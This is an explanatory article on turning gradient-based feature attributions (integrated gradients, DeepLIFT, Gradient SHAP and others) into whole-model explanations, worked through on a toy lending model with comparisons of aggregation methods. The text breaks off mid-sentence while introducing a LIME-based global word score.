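# Explaining a Whole Model by Combining Gradient-Based Attributions from Many Examples

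## From explaining one prediction to explaining a model

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output for one example, such as a photograph or a row of a table, by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column) contributed to it. The scores come from gradients, the rates at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes these. Most of the methods date from the 2010s, and researchers built them to explain single predictions.

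Many questions about a model concern more than one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer who finds a high score on that word in one question has to look at more questions to tell whether the score is a quirk of that question or reflects a rule the network applies everywhere. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that happens to occur with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

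The most common reason for wanting an explanation of a whole model is probably to look for shortcuts, but a hospital might also want to stop paying for a laboratory test that its model barely uses. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) trained a network that predicts patient mortality to rely on fewer features, by penalising it when importance, averaged over patients, was spread across many. The penalty improved the network's predictions when training data were scarce. Scientists also hope to learn something from the model itself. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) argue that a network which outperforms older models must have found some unknown knowledge, and that interpretability can reveal it. That inference is too strong, because a shortcut can also raise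 accuracy.

### A model with three features

A made-up lender's model is small enough to work through by hand. It scores loan applicants on income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and on the number of missed payments $x_3$:

$$F(x) = 2x_1 + 3\min(x_2, 2) - 4x_3$$

Savings count only up to 20,000 dollars; anything above that adds nothing. Four people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Score |
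|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A local attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for the model's output on one example. For applicant B, a reasonable list is (2, 6, −4). Income added 2 points, savings added 6 and the missed payment took away 4, giving B a score of 4. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole set of examples, for instance that savings move the score more than income does across these four people. Zhang and colleagues place "semi-local" explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, between the two.

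### How the methods score one example

Saliency is the gradient and nothing else:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. They reasoned that near any given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. They dropped the sign and, for colour images, kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. If we keep the sign, B's saliency is (2, 0, −4). Savings get zero because B is already past the cap, so slightly more savings would not change the score. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure of plain gradients, because savings did raise B's score.

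Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly the weight times the value, which is the amount the feature added to the total. B's savings still get zero, because four times zero is zero. Multiplying by the value also creates a new problem, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *SmoothGrad* with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball gets no credit, however well the classifier recognises it.

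Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, needs a second input $x'$, the baseline, to compare with. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the example and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of all zeros, B's savings go from 0 to 4. The gradient is 3 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second, so it averages 1.5, and the attribution to savings is 1.5 times 4, or 6. The attributions for all the features add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness or summation-to-delta. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. If the attributions do not add up to roughly the right total, the sum needs more points.

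Gradient SHAP replaces the single baseline with many. It draws a baseline at random from a set $D$, draws a random point on the line between that baseline and the example, computes the gradient there, and averages over many draws:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion and colleagues published this formula as expected gradients. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, an open-source attribution library, describes a version that also adds a little random noise to the example before each draw.

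Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the share it received among the units that fed into it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer. Different ways of dividing the score can meet this requirement, so LRP is a family of rules rather than one formula.

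SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of an input, computes an attribution for each noisy copy and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because an image classifier's gradient can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. A SmoothGrad map is still a local attribution because all the copies come from the same input.

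Here are the lists for the four applicants, each in the order income, savings, missed payments. Integrated gradients uses the all-zero baseline. Gradient SHAP uses the four applicants as its baselines, without added noise.

| Applicant | Saliency | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3, −4) | (6, 3, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (2, −1.5, 3) |
| B | (2, 0, −4) | (2, 0, −4) | (2, 6, −4) | (−2, 1.5, −1) |
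| C | (2, 0, −4) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 6, 0) | (0, 1.5, 3) |
| D | (2, 3, −4) | (4, 3, −8) | (4, 3, −8) | (0, −1.5, −5) |

Such disagreement is normal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a prediction is one number but an attribution has one unknown per feature, so infinitely many attributions fit the same prediction. Each method adds its own requirements to get a single answer.

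### Why someone has to choose a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. This comparison is awkward for a neural network because it has no setting for "feature absent". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that any value used to represent a missing feature must also be one the feature could actually have, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

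The lender's model has this problem in the last column, where zero missed payments is a real value, and a very good one. Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline gives applicant A no credit for a clean record, because A and the baseline both have zero missed payments. Gradient SHAP gives A 3 points for the same record, because B and D have missed payments, which brings the average across the four baselines to 0.75, and each missed payment lowers the score by 4 points. Both figures are correct, but the first compares A with an applicant who has zero of everything, and the second compares A with these four people. The model and the data don't show which comparison the lender intended.

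Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and whose output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition or a zero vector for each word in text. A near-zero output is not enough by itself. If the baseline were a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until the network's score for "elephant" fell to zero, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. Erion and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, black pixels in the example will not count as important. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats every baseline as carrying an implicit assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, which seems the right way to think about it.

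The choice of baseline matters more, if anything, when explaining a whole model. Averaging over many examples tends to reduce the random noise in single attributions, but not the bias from the baseline, because every example is compared with the same one. With the all-zero baseline, no applicant gets credit for a clean record, however many applicants the lender averages over.

### Two meanings of "global attribution"

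The word "global" also has a different sense in the technical literature. Ancona and colleagues divide attribution methods for single examples into local ones, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and global ones, which describe a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline. In their scheme, saliency is local, while gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that passes differences from a baseline backwards) are global.

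Their example is an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the money in one fund plus 10 times the money in another. The multipliers show that the next dollar should go into the second fund. But if the investor holds 100,000 dollars in the first fund and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the final sum, 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000. The distinction is useful, but its name is misleading because both answers are about one investor.

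*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library, adopts this vocabulary and classes Gradient SHAP as a global method. Applicant B's list (2, 6, −4) is therefore a global attribution in that paper's terms. Zhang and colleagues would call it local, because they use "global" for explanations of the network as a whole. Their usage is the one that fits a discussion of combining attributions, because multiplying by the input changes what a score measures, but a score can describe the model as a whole only when it is combined with scores from more examples.

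### The basic recipe

Going from local attributions to a global explanation takes four steps: compute attributions for $N$ examples, make them comparable, combine them, and report the result.

The choice of examples affects the explanation. If none of a lender's applicants had missed a payment, integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline would assign missed payments no importance, even though the model would still deduct 4 points for each one.

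The lists are easy to compare when the data is a table, because the second column means savings for everybody. Photographs are harder, because the pixel at a given position may show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. In text, a network represents each word as a vector of numbers, and Ancona and colleagues add up the scores over that vector to get one figure per word. An analyst can then group the figures by word instead of by position. Saliency also depends on units, since measuring income in single dollars would divide its gradient by 10,000 but leave gradient times input unchanged. Some analysts will also want to rescale each list so that examples with large outputs do not dominate. They can divide each list by the sum of its absolute values. Dividing by the plain total is risky because the total can be negative. Applicant D's integrated gradients add up to −1, for example, so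 dividing by their total would flip every sign.

The usual way to combine the lists is to drop the signs and average, which gives the mean absolute attribution of each feature:

$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\phi_i\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right|$$

The alternative is to keep the signs, which can give very different results. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) report in *Summarize with Caution* that many common interpretability tools produce their global scores by averaging absolute values. They call the results "makeshift" because the underlying local methods were not designed to describe a whole model. The lender's model provides some evidence for that description.

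| Method | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | missed payments, income, savings |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | income, missed payments, savings |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | savings, income, missed payments |
| Gradient SHAP | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | missed payments, savings, income |

Four methods applied to the same model and the same four people rank the features in four different orders, even though every calculation is correct. A global ranking is almost meaningless unless the reader knows which method, baseline and examples produced it.

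A single ranking like this is the most familiar way to present the result, but it can describe some applicants poorly. Integrated gradients ranks missed payments last overall, yet they have the largest of applicant D's three scores. An analyst who grouped applicants with similar scores might put A and C, whose missed payments score zero, in one group and B and D in another, and describe each group separately. Groups of examples with similar local attributions are called subpopulations, and a report in this form lists several of them, each with its own typical scores.

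Neither form suits data in which the important feature can appear at any position. A short stretch of DNA may matter to a network wherever it sits in a longer sequence, and averaging position by position would spread its score over many positions. The analyst instead cuts out the high-scoring stretches, lines them up and keeps the ones that recur, so the global explanation is a set of patterns. Biologists call these patterns motifs, and Zhang and colleagues list them as the terms in which people in bioinformatics can understand a model that takes raw sequences as input.

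## How DeepLIFT assigns credit and how it relates to other gradient methods

Integrated gradients credits applicant B's savings where the plain gradient gives zero, but it needs gradients at many points. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) also credits the savings, using one backward pass that compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* as a way to explain single predictions. The time it saves matters most when someone needs attributions for thousands of examples.

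### From differences to contributions

A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum $z$ through a nonlinear function $f$. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the example and on the baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference. Each unit $t$ then has an activation $t$ and a reference activation $t'$, and $\Delta t = t - t'$ is its difference from reference. To satisfy summation-to-delta, DeepLIFT divides the output's difference among the $n$ inputs so that their contributions $C$ add up to it:

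$$\Delta t = C_{\Delta x_1 \Delta t} + \cdots + C_{\Delta x_n \Delta t}$$

The multiplier is the contribution divided by the input's own difference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier resembles a gradient, except that it measures change over the whole step from the baseline to the example instead of an infinitely small step. Multipliers also combine across layers the way gradients do. If the inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed the output $t$, then

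$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

A program can therefore compute every input's multiplier in a single backward pass from the output. It then multiplies each one by $\Delta x_i$ to get that input's attribution.

That leaves the multipliers for the individual operations. For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weight. The bias drops out because it is the same in both runs, so DeepLIFT never gives credit to a bias. For a nonlinear function of one input, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two differences:

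$$m_{\Delta z \Delta y} = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$$

If $z$ and $z'$ are almost equal, this division becomes unstable, and DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

The function $y = \min(1, a + b)$ rises with $a + b$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. A network can compute it as $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ followed by $y = 1 - h$. The baseline is $a = b = 0$ and the example is $a = b = 1$.

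| Quantity | At the baseline | At the example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - a - b$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from $a$ to the sum is −1, from the sum to $h$ it is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, and from $h$ to $y$ it is −1. Their product is 0.5. Since $a$ moved by 1, it contributes 0.5, and so does $b$. The gradient is 0 for both inputs because a slight change in either leaves $y$ at 1, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, as DeepLIFT does, because the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from the baseline and 0 along the second.

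On the lender's model, DeepLIFT with the all-zero baseline gives the same attributions as integrated gradients for all four applicants, including (2, 6, −4) for B. The results match because each feature affects the score separately.

Gradients can also jump, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs 0 until its input $x$ passes 10. At $x = 9.9$, gradient times input gives $x$ no credit. At $x = 10.1$, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives $x$ a credit of 10.1 and the bias −10. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives $x$ exactly 0.1. In an average over many examples, jumps like this would give large scores to examples that barely cross a threshold.

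The choice of output to explain also affects whether scores from different examples are comparable. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which converts a number called the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline is zero, where the probability is 0.5. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. With both at 100, the probability is still almost 1 and each gets 0.25, so the score for $x_1$ has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit, which seems particularly sensible when the scores will be averaged. For a classifier with several classes, they suggest also subtracting each feature's mean contribution across the classes, since adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

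### Contributions that cancel out

The Rescale rule can give no credit to an input that the output depends on. For example, the smaller of two numbers, $\min(a, b)$, equals $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. Let $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, with a baseline of zeros. The ReLU outputs 0 for both the input and the baseline, so its multiplier is 0. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to $a$, even though changing $b$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

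RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule for nonlinear functions, separates the positive part $\Delta z^+$ of a unit's difference from the negative part $\Delta z^-$ and gives each its own multiplier. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, before and after adding the negative part, and averages the two:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z' + \Delta z^+) - f(z')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z' + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

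The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the same, with the plus and minus superscripts swapped. In the example, $a$ supplies the positive part, 1, and $b$ the negative part, −3. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so $\Delta y^+$ is 0.5. Adding the negative part first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the ReLU from 1 to 0, so $\Delta y^-$ is −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU from $a$, so $a$ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and $b$ gets 0.5, which is half the credit each.

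The idea of averaging over the order in which inputs arrive comes from the Shapley value, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. An exact calculation for a whole network would cover every ordering of its features. RevealCancel takes little compute because it orders only two groups of inputs at each unit.

Researchers disagree about whether (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0). Integrated gradients also gives (1, 0), because the gradient for the larger number is zero all along the line. Shrikumar and colleagues call this kind of result misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and numbers, and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The equal split has a practical advantage for ranking features. If $b$ were the larger number in every example, its mean absolute attribution under Rescale or integrated gradients would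 be zero, and a developer might conclude that the model did not need it.

However, RevealCancel can give credit to noise. Suppose a unit responds only when its total input exceeds 2, and it receives +3 from one input and −2 from another. The sum is 1, so the unit outputs zero and Rescale gives neither input any credit. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the +3 alone would have activated the unit. If sums below the threshold are just noise, these scores are noise too. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues preferred to use Rescale in the early layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel in the later layer that combines them.

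### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with another quantity in place of the slope $f'(z)$ of each nonlinear function. Ordinary backpropagation computes a gradient by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from an input to the output, then adding up the products. They also showed that replacing the slope gives ε-LRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides each unit's score in proportion to its weighted inputs, with a small number ε in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

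| Method | Quantity used at each nonlinear function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ | $x$ |
| ε-LRP | $f(z)/z$ | $x$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\big(f(z) - f(z')\big)/(z - z')$ | $x - x'$ |
| Integrated gradients | $f'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged along the line from the baseline | $x - x'$ |

The table shows when the methods agree. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ and the slope are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

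DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline equals ε-LRP if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function returns 0 for 0. Every unit is then 0 at the baseline, so DeepLIFT's ratio becomes $f(z)/z$, the ratio ε-LRP uses. In a ReLU network without biases, both methods also equal gradient × input and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients agrees because scaling the input up from zero scales every unit by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. If the model is linear, all four methods agree even with biases, provided that the baseline is zero.

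Most networks in use have biases, so exact agreement is rare. The network for $\min(1, a + b)$ has a bias of 1, which lets its ReLU be on at the baseline and off at the example. As a result, gradient times input gives (0, 0) where DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 0.5). The sigmoid breaks the other condition because it returns 0.5 for an input of 0. This makes $f(z)/z$ very large when $z$ is near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP stopped giving meaningful attributions.

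DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both average and multiply slopes, but in a different order. DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of one nonlinear function between its reference input and its actual input, and DeepLIFT multiplies these averages together. Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes first and then averages the products. The results usually differ, but Ancona and colleagues found them close in most of the networks they tested.

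The exception was networks that multiply one computed quantity by another. Ancona and colleagues give $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ as a case where DeepLIFT, as they formulate it, violates summation-to-delta. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 2. Their version uses the ordinary gradient at the multiplication, which credits each factor with the whole product, so each input gets 2 and the total is 4. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

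Adding up correctly is a weak requirement. A stronger one is that the scores for any group of features sum to the change in output from setting that group to its baseline values. Ancona and colleagues proved that these methods meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model is linear. For example, suppose the model is $\min(1, a + b)$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1 and baselines of 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both scores should be 0. But setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the scores should also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

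### DeepSHAP and the use of many baselines

Everything so far compares the example with one baseline. DeepSHAP, which Captum calls DeepLIFT SHAP, runs DeepLIFT separately against each baseline in a set $D$ and averages the attributions:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(x, x')$$

The name comes from SHAP values, which are Shapley values with the model's features as the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that DeepLIFT belongs to the same family of explanations as SHAP values, in which a prediction is a starting value plus one contribution per feature.

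An earlier method ran DeepLIFT once, using the average of the baselines as its baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) argues that the correct way to get SHAP values is to average the attributions from separate baselines. The two methods give different results for the lender's model. The four applicants have average savings of 27,500 dollars, which is above the cap. Compared with that average, applicant A loses 3 points for having only 10,000. But two of the four applicants also have 10,000, so averaging the four separate comparisons gives −1.5 points, the same as Gradient SHAP.

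*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) uses the same one-baseline-at-a-time approach to pass contributions through systems that combine different types of models, such as a neural network whose outputs feed a model made of decision trees. The approach can also explain a model's loss, the measure of its error, instead of its prediction. An analyst can then average those attributions to see which features make the predictions better or worse.

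However, DeepSHAP inherits DeepLIFT's approximations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes both methods as biased estimators of Shapley values. Using more baselines brings the average closer to what DeepSHAP would give for the full set of possible baselines, but it doesn't correct errors from the rule applied at each unit. For example, with a zero baseline, Rescale always assigns (1, 0) to the two inputs of $\min(1, 3)$, while their Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

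### Computing cost

DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per example, like a plain gradient, while integrated gradients needs one for each point it samples between the baseline and the input. The figures below are based on the comparison matrix in Captum's documentation and, for DeepSHAP, on Captum's source code. They assume 10,000 examples and 50 steps, draws or baselines, depending on the method.

| Method | Gradient computations per example | Total |
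|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input | 1 | 10,000 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 500,000 |
| Gradient SHAP | 50 | 500,000 |
| DeepSHAP | 50 | 500,000 |

These counts slightly understate DeepLIFT's computation, because each of its passes processes both the example and the baseline, which is about twice the work. The saving is still large, and it grows with the nonlinearity of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Every method needs more computation when the analyst wants to explain many outputs. *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from tangermeme, a library for analysing DNA sequence models, explains that each of these outputs needs its own backward pass.

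DeepSHAP loses DeepLIFT's speed advantage. With 50 baselines, it takes about as much computation as Gradient SHAP with 50 draws, although its result for a fixed set of baselines has no random error.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT on a more basic ground. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they argue, an attribution method should give both the same scores. They call this implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function, and integrated gradients satisfies it because it is built from gradients. DeepLIFT depends on the values of units inside the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks on which it fails:

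$$P(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$Q(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both networks compute the same function. If $x_1$ is at least 1, they return $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$, and if $x_1$ is below 1, they return 0.

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). In $P$, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the example, while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5. This halves the inputs' contributions, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. $Q$ subtracts 1 earlier, inside a unit whose only input is $x_1$. That unit goes from 0 to 2 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The sum inside the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, as does the output, so the outer multiplier is 1. The contributions are therefore 2 for $x_1$ and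 −1 for $x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. The rule does hold for a chain of units with one input each, since the intermediate differences cancel. It can fail when a unit combines several inputs, because the result then depends on whether a bias is added before or after they are combined.

One might hope that averaging over examples would smooth this out. Adding a second example, (5, 1), shows that it does not.

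| Example | DeepLIFT on $P$ | DeepLIFT on $Q$ | Integrated gradients on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (5, 1) | (3.75, −0.75) | (4, −1) | (3.75, −0.75) |
| Mean absolute attribution | (2.625, 0.625) | (3, 1) | (2.625, 0.625) |

According to DeepLIFT, $x_2$ is 60 percent more important in $Q$ than in $P$. Adding more examples would not remove this difference, because whenever the output and $x_2$ are both positive, DeepLIFT assigns $x_2$ its full negative contribution in $Q$ but a reduced one in $P$. The differences therefore all have the same sign and cannot cancel.

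Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce either of two networks that compute the same function, depending, for example, on the random starting weights. Someone who retrains a model and compares the two global rankings could then mistake a difference in how the networks are built for a difference in what they compute. This seems to be the most serious form of the problem for whole-model explanations. The objection also applies to LRP, but not to ε-LRP in a network that uses only ReLUs. There, ε-LRP equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks at (3, 1).

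"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues less convincingly for integrated gradients than against DeepLIFT. It shows that integrated gradients is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path, treats interchangeable features alike and meets the paper's other requirements. But it acknowledges that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also satisfies those requirements, so the axioms don't settle which method should replace DeepLIFT.

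DeepLIFT handles saturated functions such as $\min(1, a + b)$, where plain gradients fail, and it needs only a small fraction of the computation that integrated gradients does. For a very large dataset, the realistic alternatives to DeepLIFT may be plain gradients or integrated gradients on far fewer examples. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule can also credit both inputs when they work against each other, which integrated gradients may not.

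RevealCancel removes the discrepancy between $P$ and $Q$. It gives both networks the exact Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5) at (3, 1) and (3.5, −0.5) at (5, 1), because the two inputs are combined only once, with opposite signs. RevealCancel still works unit by unit, so the same agreement isn't guaranteed in a deeper network.

### What current software computes

Many users don't have the option of using RevealCancel. According to Captum's *DeepLift* page, the library implements only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. The original DeepLIFT code includes RevealCancel, but its developers tested it with old versions of Keras (2.2.4) and TensorFlow (1.14). A Captum user would therefore get the Rescale figures for $P$ and $Q$.

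A program also has to recognise each nonlinear operation before it can replace the gradient. Programs usually do this with a dictionary of operations to override, according to tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, applies Rescale only to activation functions that work on one number at a time, and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

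This matters for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because their attention mechanism multiplies vectors that are all computed from the input. It then turns the results into weights with a softmax function and multiplies again. The original DeepLIFT rules cover only weighted sums with fixed weights and functions of a single input, so they don't cover these multiplications.

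Captum's source code, as of June 2026, fills much of this gap. It has rules for multiplication, division, matrix multiplication, softmax and GELU, an activation function common in transformers. When both factors of a product differ from their baseline values, Captum averages over the two orders in which they could change. On $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (3, 1), this gives each input 1, for the correct total of 2.

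Captum still has no rule for SiLU, an activation function in many recent language models, or for PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer. It also has none for the fused attention function, which performs all the steps of attention in one call. Captum uses the ordinary gradient for these operations without any specific warning. Two transformers with the same weights could therefore get different attributions if one calls the fused function and the other carries out the steps separately. Captum does stop with an error if a network reuses an activation module.

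Anyone who averages DeepLIFT scores from a transformer should check the convergence delta, which Captum can return. This is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output. A large gap on many examples means that the average describes some mixture of DeepLIFT and plain gradients. A gap of zero suggests that no rules are missing, but it doesn't show that the credit went to the right features, since $P$ and $Q$ both have a gap of exactly zero.

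## What combining attributions keeps and what it loses

The lender's four applicants have twelve integrated gradients scores in total, and ranking the features reduces these to three, one per feature. How the analyst combines the scores determines which information is kept. Only some of the errors in the local attributions average out.

### Ways to combine the scores

The signed mean of feature $i$ keeps the plus and minus signs:

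$$\bar\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi_i\big(x^{(n)}\big)$$

Signed means preserve summation-to-delta. With the all-zero baseline, the lender's signed means are 4 for income, 4.5 for savings and −3 for missed payments, which add up to the applicants' average score of 5.5. The drawback is that a feature's signed mean is zero if it raises some outputs and lowers others by the same total amount.

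An analyst using Gradient SHAP can accidentally make every signed mean zero, apart from sampling error, by using the same examples as baselines and as the inputs to average over. The average gradient along the line between applicants A and B is the same in both directions, but the difference between the two inputs changes sign. The attributions for each pair of examples therefore cancel, whatever the model. The lender's Gradient SHAP scores for income are 2, −2, 0 and 0, which average to zero. DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule has the same problem.

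The mean absolute attribution prevents this cancellation but loses the direction of the effect, and its values no longer add up to a change in output.

An analyst can also compute either average separately for each class. If $S_c$ is the set of examples that the model assigns to class $c$, the mean absolute attribution for that class is

$$\Phi_{i,c} = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{n \in S_c}\left|\phi_i\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right|$$

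Normalising each example first gives every example the same total weight:

$$\tilde\phi_i(x) = \frac{\phi_i(x)}{\sum_j |\phi_j(x)|}$$

The cost is that an example on which no feature matters much then counts as heavily as any other.

The last option is to count how often a feature is among the $k$ largest scores:

$$T_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{n : \big|\phi_i(x^{(n)})\big| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest for } x^{(n)}\right\}$$

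One extreme score can't distort this count. But if $k$ is 10, a feature that always ranks eleventh gets zero.

Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5, so A and C get loans and B and D don't. Integrated gradients then gives these results.

| Summary | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 4 | 4.5 | −3 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute attribution, approved applicants | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
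| Mean absolute attribution, rejected applicants | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Mean absolute attribution after normalising | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Share of applicants for whom the feature ranks first | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Missed payments rank last in the overall average but first in the average for rejected applicants, who are probably the people most interested in an explanation. Per-class averages take almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave them out.

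### Why frequent words come out on top

If the analyst adds up each word's scores across documents, a common word like "the" can have a higher total than "terrible" simply because it appears in almost every document.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, studied this problem under the name GALE. They used local explanations from LIME, which doesn't need gradients. LIME changes an example at random many times, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. The developers of LIME had proposed a global score for each word $j$, where $W_{nj}$ is the word's score in document $n$:

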